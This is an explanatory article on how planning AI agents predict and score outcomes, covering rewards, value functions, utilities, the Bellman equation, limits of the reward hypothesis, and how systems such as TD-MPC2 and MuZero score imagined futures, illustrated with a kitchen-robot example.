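# How an AI agent scores the outcomes it predicts: value functions and their limits

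## How an agent predicts outcomes and scores them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. Chess programs and the software that drives a robot arm are both agents. Some agents react directly, as when a trained network receives a camera image and outputs a motor command. Others plan by predicting what several possible actions would lead to, scoring each predicted outcome, and taking the action whose outcome scores best. The part that makes the predictions is called the world model. The part that scores them has various names, depending on how it works and who built it, and "evaluator" is a general term for all of them.

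How well a planning agent performs depends largely on its forecast and its score. If the forecast is wrong, or the score favours the wrong outcome, the agent can follow its procedure perfectly and still make a bad choice.

### The loop

The agent proposes some actions, predicts their results, scores the results, takes the action with the best score, then observes the world again and repeats the process. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes a version for robot arms. The robot starts from its current camera frame, and five saved versions of a trained controller propose candidate movements, each a short sequence of motor commands. For each candidate, a world model generates a video of what would follow, and a second network scores the video by estimating how likely the task is to succeed. The robot carries out the highest-scoring movement without correcting it partway, then takes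 a new camera frame and starts over.

Other designs use different components but follow the same order. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) sketches an architecture by LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, in which an "actor" module proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts the states that would follow, and a "cost" module turns the prediction into one number. This number represents the agent's discomfort, so lower is better, but it is equivalent to a score with the sign reversed. The agent then outputs only the first action of the best sequence. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, call this a "perception-planning-action cycle" and compare it to model predictive control, a standard engineering technique. The main difference they identify is that the agent has to learn its world model.

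After one action, or one short run of actions, the agent discards the rest of its plan because the next observation is better information than the old prediction. If a robot expected to be holding a plate but finds that it isn't, it can plan again from its actual situation.

Replanning also compensates for a weak evaluator, so a high success rate doesn't necessarily mean the evaluator is good. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) tested two released world models by executing the action sequences their planners had considered, including those the planners would have rejected. The score picked better actions than chance on three of four simulated tasks, but it often passed over a successful sequence that the search had already found. Planning still succeeded on every task in which the robot could observe and replan. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a study of models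 that produce actions and predicted video together, likewise found that when candidate actions led to different outcomes, only a minority succeeded, and that the scores it tested often missed them. An agent may therefore be able to produce good plans without being good at recognising them.

The loop is appealing because it lets the robot compare several imagined futures before it commits to any of them, as the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes. Mistakes the robot makes in these imagined futures cause no physical damage.

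### States, rewards and returns

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. The example here is a kitchen robot that has to clear a table.

The **state** is the situation at a given moment, such as where the dishes are, where the arm is, and what the gripper holds. An **action** is anything the robot can do next, such as closing the gripper or moving left. A **policy** is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state. It may be a simple table, a trained network, or the whole planning loop. The **world model** predicts the next state from a given state and action. Repeatedly feeding the predicted state back into the model with another action produces a **rollout**, which is one predicted future. When the outcome is uncertain, the same plan can have several rollouts, some more probable than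 others.

The **reward function** says how good each step is in itself. For the kitchen robot it might give 10 for a clear table and 0 for every step before that. Rewards arrive at different times, so the agent needs a way to add them up, and the usual way is to count later rewards for less. The sum is the **return**:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The **discount factor**, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 if it arrives now, 9 at step 1, 8.1 at step 2 and only about 3.5 at step 10. An agent with a low discount factor gives little weight to later rewards.

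No agent can simulate the future forever. It needs some way to judge a situation in which the rollout stops but the task goes on, and this is the job of the **value function**, a learned estimate of the return to expect from a state if the agent follows a given policy from there. Reward and value come apart all the time. Stacking the plates earns the kitchen robot nothing, yet the state with stacked plates has a high value, because a clear table is close. (The Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it.)

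Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write out how a planner can put reward and value together. For a rollout of N steps,

score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹rᴺ⁻¹ + γᴺV(final state)

where V is the value function. The agent adds up the predicted rewards for as long as the rollout lasts, then lets the value function stand in for everything afterwards. The rollouts are often short. Three steps is common, according to Chang and colleagues, partly because errors in the world model pile up as the rollout gets longer.

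**Search** means generating many candidate plans, running each through the world model, and keeping those with the highest scores. There are many search algorithms, and for all of them the number of possible plans multiplies with each added step. Chang and colleagues describe a case with ten possible actions at each step, where one leads towards the reward and the other nine lead to a dead end. A thousand random three-step plans will include a working one with a probability of about 0.63. For a thousand ten-step plans, the probability is about one in ten million. The world model and the value function are both perfect in this example, so if the agent fails, the only reason is that it didn't generate a working plan.

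### The careful plan and the hurried plan

Suppose the kitchen robot has found two plans for clearing the table and scores them with a discount factor of 0.9. The careful plan takes the dishes in two loads and clears the table at step 2. The hurried plan takes everything at once and clears the table at step 1, but has a 30% chance of breaking a cup. A broken cup gives a reward of −5 at the same step.

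The careful plan has a single rollout. Its only reward is 10 at step 2, so its score is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

The hurried plan has two possible outcomes. If the cup survives, the robot gets 10 at step 1, worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.0. If the cup breaks, it gets 10 − 5 = 5, worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Weighting these values by their probabilities gives 0.7 × 9.0 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 7.65. The robot correctly picks the careful plan.

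The decision is fairly close. With a discount factor of 0.8, the careful plan would score 6.4 and the hurried one 6.8, so the robot would hurry even though its beliefs about cups were the same. The discount factor is therefore part of what the designers ask for, even if they chose it for convenience.

### Three faults that lead to the same broken cup

Now put one fault at a time into the robot and leave everything else correct.

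| Fault | Careful plan | Hurried plan | Robot picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 7.65 | Careful |
| World model puts the chance of breakage at 10% | 8.1 | 8.55 | Hurried |
| Value function rates the half-finished careful plan at 8, when 9 is correct | 7.2 | 7.65 | Hurried |
| Reward function leaves out cups | 8.1 | 9.0 | Hurried |

The wrong breakage figure is a **prediction error**, meaning that the world model predicts the wrong outcome. Such an error does not always lead to a wrong choice. The hurried plan scores higher than the careful one only when the predicted chance of breakage is below 20%, so a robot that puts it at 25% still chooses correctly despite its faulty world model.

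*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested the same point in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter to the task, such as the position of the key, and six are distractions, such as the position of a wandering object. The researchers added noise to correct predictions and compared models whose total error differed by only 1%. The agent reached the goal 97% of the time when the noise affected only the distractions, as often as with a perfect model, but 37% of the time when it affected numbers that mattered. The planner always had the true reward and exact values, so the prediction errors alone caused the gap. We can't infer from a toy world with artificial noise how large the gap would be for a real robot, but the experiment shows that average accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality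 of decisions. The researchers also found that learned models were systematically biased on rare events that decide the outcome, and errors on rare events barely change an average. A breaking cup could easily be one of those events if the cups in the robot's training data mostly survive.

The second fault is an **estimation error**, in which the world model is accurate but the value function misjudges how much reward will follow. Suppose the robot simulates the hurried plan to the end but stops simulating the longer, careful plan at step 1, with half the dishes gone. The reward of 10 is then one step away, so the correct value of that state is 9, which gives the careful plan its earlier score of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the value function returns 8 instead, the score drops to 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and the robot chooses the hurried plan.

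If the robot had simulated one more step, the sum would not have included the bad estimate. This trade-off holds more generally. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a limit on how far a planner that looks several steps ahead can fall short of the best possible policy, with separate terms for the error of the world model, the error of the value function and the shortfall of the search. *Look Before Leap* (2025) derives a similar bound and concludes that a longer lookahead depends more on the world model and less on the value function. A longer lookahead therefore helps when the value function is the worse of the two. These worst-case results are a poor guide to the robot's typical performance, but they do justify treating world-model error and value-function error as different quantities.

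The last fault is a **specification error**, where the reward function itself differs from what the designers want. The robot correctly predicts that three cups in ten will break, but the reward function doesn't count broken cups, so the hurried plan keeps its full 9.0. Too small a penalty would lead to the same choice. At 3 per broken cup instead of 5, the hurried plan scores 8.19 and still wins. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to all the others. Its well-known example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase on the way.

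In all three cases, someone watching would see the robot hurry and occasionally break a cup. Telling the faults apart matters because they need different repairs.

Better forecasting corrects the prediction error. The robot collects the data it needs by acting on its mistaken forecast, because it expects one cup in ten to break and then sees three in ten break. Improving the world model alone can also help in practice. *Learning What Actions Change* replaced the world model with one trained to capture the effects of actions more faithfully, and kept the same proposals and success estimator. Success on one of its two robot set-ups rose by 8.4 percentage points on average.

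More experience can correct the estimation error, but only if the robot occasionally tries the careful plan despite its low score. The value function scores a half-finished careful plan too low, and a robot that always hurries never reaches that point, so it can't learn that the score is wrong.

Neither remedy fixes the specification error. The robot predicts an average return of 9.0 from the hurried plan, and it gets 9.0 under its reward function. Cups also break at the rate it predicted. Because its predictions match the results, a learning procedure has no error to correct. A more accurate world model would predict the breakage more precisely, but the reward function would still ignore it. Someone who cares about the cups has to notice that they are breaking and change the reward function.

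## Reward, value and utility are different scores

The kitchen robot's designers gave it a reward of 10 points for a clear table. A half-cleared table, one step from the finish, had a value of 9, and the careful plan as a whole scored 8.1, which can serve as a utility. The three scores are easy to confuse because higher is better for all of them, but they apply to different things and change for different reasons.

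### Exact definitions

A **reward** scores a single step, and R(s) is the reward for being in state s at that step. Some reward functions also depend on the action a and are written R(s, a).

A **value** depends on both a state and a policy. Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π, meaning the average return over all possible futures, weighted by their probability. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines the closely related Q-value, Qπ(s, a), as the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows π.

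A **utility** is a score for a whole outcome or a whole history (everything the agent observed and did, in order). An agent with a utility function prefers the plan with the highest expected utility. In practice, it has to work out expected utilities from its world model's predictions.

The return of a history is one possible utility function, so an agent that maximises discounted reward also maximises a utility. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* spells out the conversion. Converting a utility function into rewards is harder, because utility can depend on the combination of steps. For example, a utility function could give 10 points to any evening on which all the dishes ended up in one cupboard, whichever cupboard that was, even though no single step earns those points.

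### The Bellman equation

Take the first reward out of a return, and what remains is another return that starts one step later, multiplied by the discount factor:

G = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Averaging both sides over the possible futures gives the equation named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman:

Vπ(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) Vπ(s′)

R(s) is the reward at the current step. π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and P(s′ | s, π(s)) is the probability that this action leads to the next state s′. In a planning agent, these probabilities come from the world model. Vπ(s′) is the value of the next state under the same policy. Σ sums over all possible next states, giving their average value weighted by probability. The discount factor γ multiplies this average because the next state is one step away.

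Values depend on the policy because it appears on both sides of the equation. The half-cleared table, for example, has a reward of 0, but its value of 9 was calculated for a policy that carries away the second load immediately.

A dawdling policy carries off the second load with a probability of one half at each step, and otherwise rearranges the dishes and leaves the table half cleared. Its value v satisfies

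v = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × v)

which gives v = 4.5 / 0.55, or about 8.2. If the robot rearranges the dishes forever, the equation becomes v = 0.9v and the value is 0. The table looks the same in all three cases and its reward is always 0.

This complicates the idea of an estimation error, because a value function can be accurate for the policy it learned from and still be wrong for a better one. A value function that learned from a dawdling robot would correctly put the half-cleared table at 8.2 for that robot. Suppose the robot then uses that number to score the careful plan, which carries off the second load promptly. The plan gets 0.9 × 8.2, or about 7.4, instead of 8.1, so it scores below the hurried plan's 7.65.

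A planner would ideally use the values of the best policy. These satisfy the same equation, except that the agent takes whichever action makes the right-hand side largest:

V\*(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′)

An agent with exact values of this kind would not need long searches. In any finite problem where the present state contains everything relevant to the future, a policy is the best possible from every starting state if and only if it always picks an action with the highest optimal Q-value. Shakerinava and colleagues call this the fundamental theorem of such problems.

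Rewards can also change without changing the best policy. Suppose the robot gets a bonus whenever it moves to a state closer to the finish, and loses the same bonus whenever it moves away. With the right discounting, the bonuses cancel over the whole evening except for an amount fixed by the starting state, so they can't affect which policy is best. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. On their account, a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the ranking of policies that all the rewards together produce.

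### Scoring events instead of complete worlds

A utility function over complete histories makes simple questions laborious. To find out how bad it is that a cup breaks tonight, you would have to score every possible evening with a broken cup and then take the average. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out a different approach in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), where the score belongs to the proposition itself. The **desirability** of a proposition is the probability-weighted average over the ways it could be true. If A and B can't both be true, then

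des(A or B) = [P(A) des(A) + P(B) des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose there is a 27% chance that a cup breaks and the robot still clears the table, with a desirability of 5, and a 3% chance that a cup breaks and the robot gives up, with a desirability of −5. The desirability of "a cup breaks" is then (0.27 × 5 − 0.03 × 5) / 0.30 = 4. If the robot were as likely to give up as to finish after breaking a cup, the desirability of "a cup breaks" would be 0, even though the desirabilities of the two outcomes had not changed. Desirability therefore mixes beliefs with preferences. Value does too, since it is an average over the futures that could follow from a state.

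In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski uses Jeffrey's theory to criticise a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a rational agent's utility function assigns a number to every complete physical description of the universe, and a computer program could calculate that number to any desired accuracy. Demski keeps the rest of standard decision theory, including probabilities and expected utilities, but argues that an agent can start from events and doesn't need complete worlds.

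Part of his case concerns the utility function's input. If someone cares about beauty and the input is a list of particles, the function has to contain a beauty detector. In Jeffrey's framework, tables and quarks have equal standing because an agent can have beliefs about both. The framework also doesn't require complete worlds to exist, since it may always be possible to describe an event in more detail.

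The rest of his case concerns computability. Suppose you get 10 points for pressing a button on any day you like, and −10 if you never press it. A program that reads the history day by day can output 10 once it finds a press, but if you never press the button, it keeps reading forever and never outputs −10. Reductive utility therefore excludes this preference, even though it is easy to state.

An agent that scores events avoids this difficulty because it only needs a probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of ½ to never pressing, ¼ to pressing on the first day, ⅛ to pressing on the second, and so on. Its expected score is 0 at the start, −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two. Pressing now is worth 10, so it presses immediately.

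A reviewer whose critique was published with the essay agrees that the input problem is real but finds Jeffrey's framework an incomplete solution, because it doesn't specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions or how observations should change their desirability. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs utility functions that no program can compute, and gives an example where scoring events doesn't help. Someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. The probability that the button ever gets pressed is then Chaitin's constant, a number that provably no program can compute. Preferences like these can also leave the agent with no best plan. If every day of delay added a little to the 10 points, pressing tomorrow would always beat pressing today, but never pressing would still be worst.

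Demski replied that he had bundled several separate points into a false dichotomy to illustrate them. The reviewer seems right about computation, since an expectation can be as hard to compute as the underlying function. But Demski's more modest claim still holds that an agent can score events coherently without first scoring complete worlds. Planning agents already do something similar. The Bellman equation relates each state's value to the values of the states that can follow it, so a value function can be coherent without anyone scoring a complete future.

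### When preferences reduce to one number

So far we have assumed that a single number can express everything that matters about an outcome. The classic argument for this comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They set out four axioms about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with probabilities attached. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains the axioms with everyday examples.

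*Completeness* requires that for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. *Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. *Independence* requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. For example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. *Continuity* requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

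Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which a lottery ranks higher exactly when its expected utility is higher.

Utilities can be set by finding the break-even point between a gamble and a certain outcome. In this example, a perfectly cleared table has a utility of 1 and an uncleared table has a utility of 0. If an agent is indifferent between a clear table with one broken cup for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of a perfectly cleared table and a 50% chance of an uncleared one, the broken-cup outcome has a utility of 0.5. The kitchen robot has this preference if it gets a reward of 10 for a clear table and −5 for a broken cup, all at the same step.

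The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change any preferences, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A utility of 7 therefore has no meaning on its own, but we can meaningfully say that one improvement is twice as large as another.

Real people often violate the axioms, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people pursue a goal is distinct from how the goal could be expressed. The distinction is fair, but it defends the axioms only if people's goals fit them better than their choices do, which remains an assumption.

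### The reward hypothesis

A utility function scores whole histories, while reinforcement learning uses a reward at every step. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the **reward hypothesis**, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal.

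Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories. If the preference satisfies the four axioms, it has a utility function. The reward for each step can then be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. This reward can depend on the whole history, but standard algorithms need a **Markov reward**, which depends only on the latest step.

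A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom. Write t·A for a step t followed by a future A. The axiom amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

In words, putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but only by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends on the step and not on the futures. Now let B be the empty future, with a utility of 0, and call the utility of the step alone r(t). The equation becomes

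u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

which is a reward plus a discounted score for the rest, just as in the Bellman equation. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward and a discount factor of this kind can express a preference exactly when it satisfies all five axioms. The hypothesis is therefore true for some goals and false for others.

The discount factor is derived from the preference, as the rewards are, and it may differ from step to step. This supports treating it as part of the goal.

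### A task that no reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already found goals that fall outside the hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). In one of their definitions, a task divides the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function must at least give every acceptable policy a higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable one. For some tasks no Markov reward can do this, and the proof for the simplest case is only a few lines long.

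Suppose the kitchen robot alternates between working at lunch and dinner, whatever it does. At each meal it puts the dishes on the left or right shelf. The household doesn't mind which shelf it uses as long as it uses the same one at both meals. The household therefore accepts "always left" and "always right", but not the two policies that use different shelves at lunch and dinner.

Let N₁ be the discounted number of lunches, 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, and N₂ the discounted number of dinners, γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …. The robot can't influence which meal comes next, so N₁ and N₂ are the same for every policy.

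| Lunch shelf | Dinner shelf | Acceptable? | Value from the first lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | N₁R(lunch, left) + N₂R(dinner, left) |
| Right | Right | Yes | N₁R(lunch, right) + N₂R(dinner, right) |
| Left | Right | No | N₁R(lunch, left) + N₂R(dinner, right) |
| Right | Left | No | N₁R(lunch, right) + N₂R(dinner, left) |

The values of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as the values of the two unacceptable ones, because both sums contain the same four terms. But if each acceptable policy had a higher value than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have the larger sum. So no choice of rewards can express the task, whatever the discount factor.

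Abel and colleagues prove the opposite case, in which the agent has to act differently in the two states, and note that no reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid either. The theorem establishes only that such combinations of task and environment exist. Abel and Ho informally restate it as holding for any finite environment, which is too strong, because with a single state and two actions, a reward can express every possible choice of acceptable policies.

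The failures also occur in randomly drawn tasks. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks for each of many small environments, most of them with four states and three actions, and under nearly all conditions some of the tasks had no matching reward function. Rewards could express fewer tasks when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. For any given task and environment, an efficient algorithm finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. However, a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may be unable to choose a suitable one.

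Bowling and colleagues dismiss one kind of counterexample, in which the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Such policies produce identical histories, so nobody who cares about what happens has a reason to prefer one. In the shelf task, however, the household does care whether the shelves match, so the better shelf at dinner is whichever one was used at lunch. This preference breaks the fifth axiom, under which an earlier step can shrink the difference between two options but can't reverse which one is better.

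### What more memory can repair

The obvious fix is to let the robot remember which shelf it used last. "Dinner" then becomes two states, "dinner after left" and "dinner after right", and the designers can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot uses the same shelf as last time. The reward is Markov again because the present state now includes the relevant history. The reward can also come from a designer who sees more than the agent does, and Bowling and colleagues show that their theorem also holds in that case.

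A reward machine is a small automaton that reads events, keeps track of a few conditions and outputs the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as holding just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov, so that standard algorithms work again. The classical version outputs fixed numbers, so it can't represent a noisy reward, such as the price of ore whose purity varies. The stochastic version outputs probability distributions instead.

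*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can rank policies by whether they act differently in two states, which Markov rewards cannot do. Formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the table is eventually clear", can too. But temporal logic cannot express another ranking that Markov rewards express easily. The long-run average reward cannot express it either, although Abel and Ho list it as more expressive than Markov reward. These ways of stating a goal therefore cannot be ordered simply from weaker to stronger.

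Remembering past events multiplies the number of states an agent has to value. A robot that remembers which of two shelves it used at each of the last ten meals has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of every kitchen state and needs a value for each. Abel and colleagues concentrate on Markov rewards partly because of this growth. For matching shelves, the robot only needs to remember the last shelf, but someone has to know the goal well enough to decide what it can forget.

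Scoring complete histories avoids that decision, but it makes the claim that an agent has a utility function almost uninformative. Whatever the robot does, some function assigns 1 to the histories in which it does exactly that and 0 to all others, so the robot maximises a utility function even if it only spins in circles. The claim is informative only if we limit what the function can depend on.

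### Incomparable goods, strict priorities and risk

Giving the agent more memory helps when a person's preferences violate the fifth axiom, but not when they violate completeness, continuity or independence, because they would still violate those axioms if the agent remembered everything.

Completeness fails when someone can't compare two goods. The philosopher Ruth Chang has discussed justice and mercy as an example. Being unable to compare them is different from being indifferent, because a small extra benefit on one side would settle the choice for an indifferent person but might not for someone who can't compare the two. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing a goal as a reward function rules out such cases in advance. A forced choice between such goods may be arbitrary, so a defender of single scores can't assume that whatever the agent does reveals a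 ranking. A number derived from an arbitrary choice would record a preference that nobody had. One alternative is to keep several utility functions and call a plan better only when they all agree. This leaves many pairs of plans unranked, so the agent needs another rule for choosing between them.

A strict priority breaks continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a plan worse than every plan without it. Suppose that outcome is a kitchen fire, and compare a good evening and a mediocre one, both without a fire. No mixture of the good evening and the fire is exactly as good as the mediocre evening, because the mixture is worse if it includes any chance of fire and better if it includes none. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that these preferences require two numbers. The agent first compares the plans' probabilities of avoiding a fire, and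 it considers how good the plans are otherwise only if those probabilities are equal. The mathematician Melvin Hausner had shown in 1954 that preferences without continuity lead in general to ordered lists of numbers.

A very large penalty only approximates a strict priority. If the penalty for a fire is a million points, the robot will still accept a chance of fire below about one in a million to gain one point. This may not matter in a known environment with finitely many policies, because the differences in risk between those policies can't be arbitrarily small, so a large enough penalty leads to the same choices as a strict priority. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler single reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed, and that goals which allow no trade-off may be uncommon in practice. A strict priority is also extreme, since the robot would give up any amount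 of usefulness to reduce the risk of fire by one part in a trillion.

Designers often prefer a limit, such as at most 0.3 broken cups per evening on average. Bowling and colleagues show that such limits can violate independence. Suppose a fast plan breaks 0.5 cups on average and a slow plan breaks none. The limit rules out the fast plan, so the slow one is better. Now suppose a coin is tossed each evening and the robot stays off on tails. The fast plan then breaks only 0.25 cups on average, which the limit allows, so the fast plan is better. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, under a strict priority there is always a fixed policy that is best from every starting state, but under a limit there may be no such policy and the agent may have to choose actions at random.

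Most goals involve trade-offs that people are willing to make. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its designers have consistent preferences about every trade-off, including those with uncertain outcomes, the theorem guarantees that a single score can represent those preferences, although finding the right weights could be very hard. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes how widely a single score applies. It responds to a paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, who claim that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. The claim about weighted combinations is correct, but it doesn't cover strict priorities or limits on an average.

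A single reward can represent some attitudes to risk but not others. Suppose the robot scores an evening by the square root of its total points. A certain 100 points scores 10, while an even chance of 0 or 200 scores only about 7.1 on average, so the robot prefers the certain 100. This way of scoring satisfies the four axioms, but the robot must keep track of its running total, because an extra point is worth less once it has many. Abel and Ho cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that also adds such a quantity to the agent's state, so the agent can pursue goals such as keeping the return within a certain range.

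Another common way to express caution is to subtract a penalty for variance, which measures how widely results spread around their average. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1. With a penalty of four times the variance, choosing the opposite scores 1 and always choosing 1 scores 0.5. The agent has to remember its first reward to choose the opposite, and once the state includes that first reward, an ordinary reward can produce the same behaviour.

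However much memory the agent has, the penalty can still produce unjustified rankings. If the penalty is 0.2 times the variance, the agent prefers a certain 12 points to a certain 10. But an even chance of 12 or nothing scores 6 − 7.2 = −1.2, while an even chance of 10 or nothing scores 5 − 5 = 0. The agent therefore prefers the gamble on 10, although the gamble on 12 gives more points if it wins and the same if it loses.

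## How working systems score imagined futures

Most working planners reduce an outcome to a single number, usually an estimate of the discounted return, but they compute it in different ways. TD-MPC2 and MuZero search through imagined futures before every action. Dreamer trains its policy on imagined futures, then acts without searching. V-JEPA 2 plans without a reward, comparing the predicted state with a goal instead.

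### Planning three steps ahead

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) uses five networks to learn to control simulated bodies and robot arms. An encoder compresses the current observation into a **latent state**, a list of numbers that represents the situation. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a reward network predicts the reward for that step. A value network estimates the return still to come, and a policy network suggests actions to try. The agent never converts a latent state back into an image. Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and doesn't necessarily improve control, so they train the world model to focus on what helps predict returns.

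For a three-step plan, the usual sum of predicted rewards and a final value becomes

score = R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + γ²R(z₂, a₂) + γ³Q(z₃, a₃)

Here z₀ is the encoded present, and the dynamics network predicts z₁, z₂ and z₃ in turn. The reward network outputs R, and the value network estimates Q, the Q-value at the end of the rollout.

For each decision, the planner draws 512 plans, 24 from the policy network and the rest at random. It scores them all, keeps the best 64, and moves the centre of its random draws towards these, giving the highest-scoring plans the most weight. After six rounds, it carries out the first action of the resulting plan. The next search starts from what remains of that plan.

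The horizon is short for the two reasons Chang and colleagues give. Model errors accumulate with each step, and the number of possible plans grows. The second problem is severe for TD-MPC2. One of the simulated bodies it controls is a dog whose action at each step consists of 38 numbers, so a three-step plan has 114 numbers and a ten-step plan has 380.

Planning over a short horizon makes an agent depend heavily on its value network. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 point at every step forever and the discount factor is 0.99. The full return is 100 points, of which the first three steps contribute 2.97 and the value network has to estimate the other 97.03. An error of just over 3% in that estimate is therefore as large as all three predicted rewards together.

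The value network learns from the Bellman equation. Its training target for each state includes its own estimate for the next state, so an error in one state can spread to the states before it. Hansen and colleagues train five versions of the network and compute each target using the lower of the estimates from two randomly picked versions, which counteracts overestimation.

They also set the discount factor by a rule of thumb. For a task of T steps, it is 1 − 5/T, kept between 0.95 and 0.995, so a task of 500 steps gets 0.99. A different discount factor can reverse a choice between two plans, as in the kitchen robot example.

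Using the same settings for all 104 tasks, TD-MPC2 outperformed the earlier methods that Hansen and colleagues tested. When the task was to pick up any of 74 different objects with a robot arm, TD-MPC2 succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the other methods failed to learn the task with the same amount of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, though it lists robustness and transfer between tasks as open problems. Chang and colleagues have since built a similar planner, MRS.Q, which uses the lowest estimate from several value functions because search tends to favour actions whose values are overestimated. They report better results than earlier methods on more than 50 tasks.

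### Passing values up a tree

In a board game, the agent chooses from a list of separate moves, so it can explore them as a branching tree. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind system that searches such a tree without being given the rules. One network turns the board or screen into a hidden state. A second predicts the reward and the next hidden state for a given move. A third takes a hidden state and outputs its value and a probability for each possible move. Training only requires the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities to be accurate, so the hidden states don't have to resemble the board.

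MuZero builds its tree through repeated simulations, 800 per move in board games. Each simulation begins at the present position and works its way down the tree, at every position following the move with the highest

Q + 1.25 × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far, and P is the probability the network gave the move before the search. (The exact formula replaces 1.25 with a factor that grows slowly, reaching about 1.29 after 800 simulations.) Suppose the search has made 100 visits from a position. One move has a Q of 0.6, a P of 0.5 and 80 visits, which gives it a score of about 0.68. Another has a Q of 0.5, a P of 0.3 and only 5 visits, which gives it a score of about 1.13. The search tries the second move next, despite its lower average, because it has visited that move far less often.

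When the simulation reaches a move it hasn't tried, the networks predict the reward, the new hidden state and the value v of that state. The search then passes this value back up the path. If the new state is three moves deep, the estimates for the positions along the path are

G₃ = v

G₂ = r₃ + γv

G₁ = r₂ + γr₃ + γ²v

where r₂ and r₃ are the predicted rewards for the second and third moves. Each estimate goes into the average for the move that led to that position. With γ at 0.9, r₂ at 2, r₃ at 0 and v at 10, G₁ is 2 + 0 + 8.1 = 10.1. If the first move had an average of 8.1 after three visits, its new average is (3 × 8.1 + 10.1) / 4 = 8.6. A good position deep in the tree thus raises the score of the first move towards it. One misjudged position has less influence as visits accumulate, but averaging doesn't help if the value network misjudges a whole type of position in the same direction.

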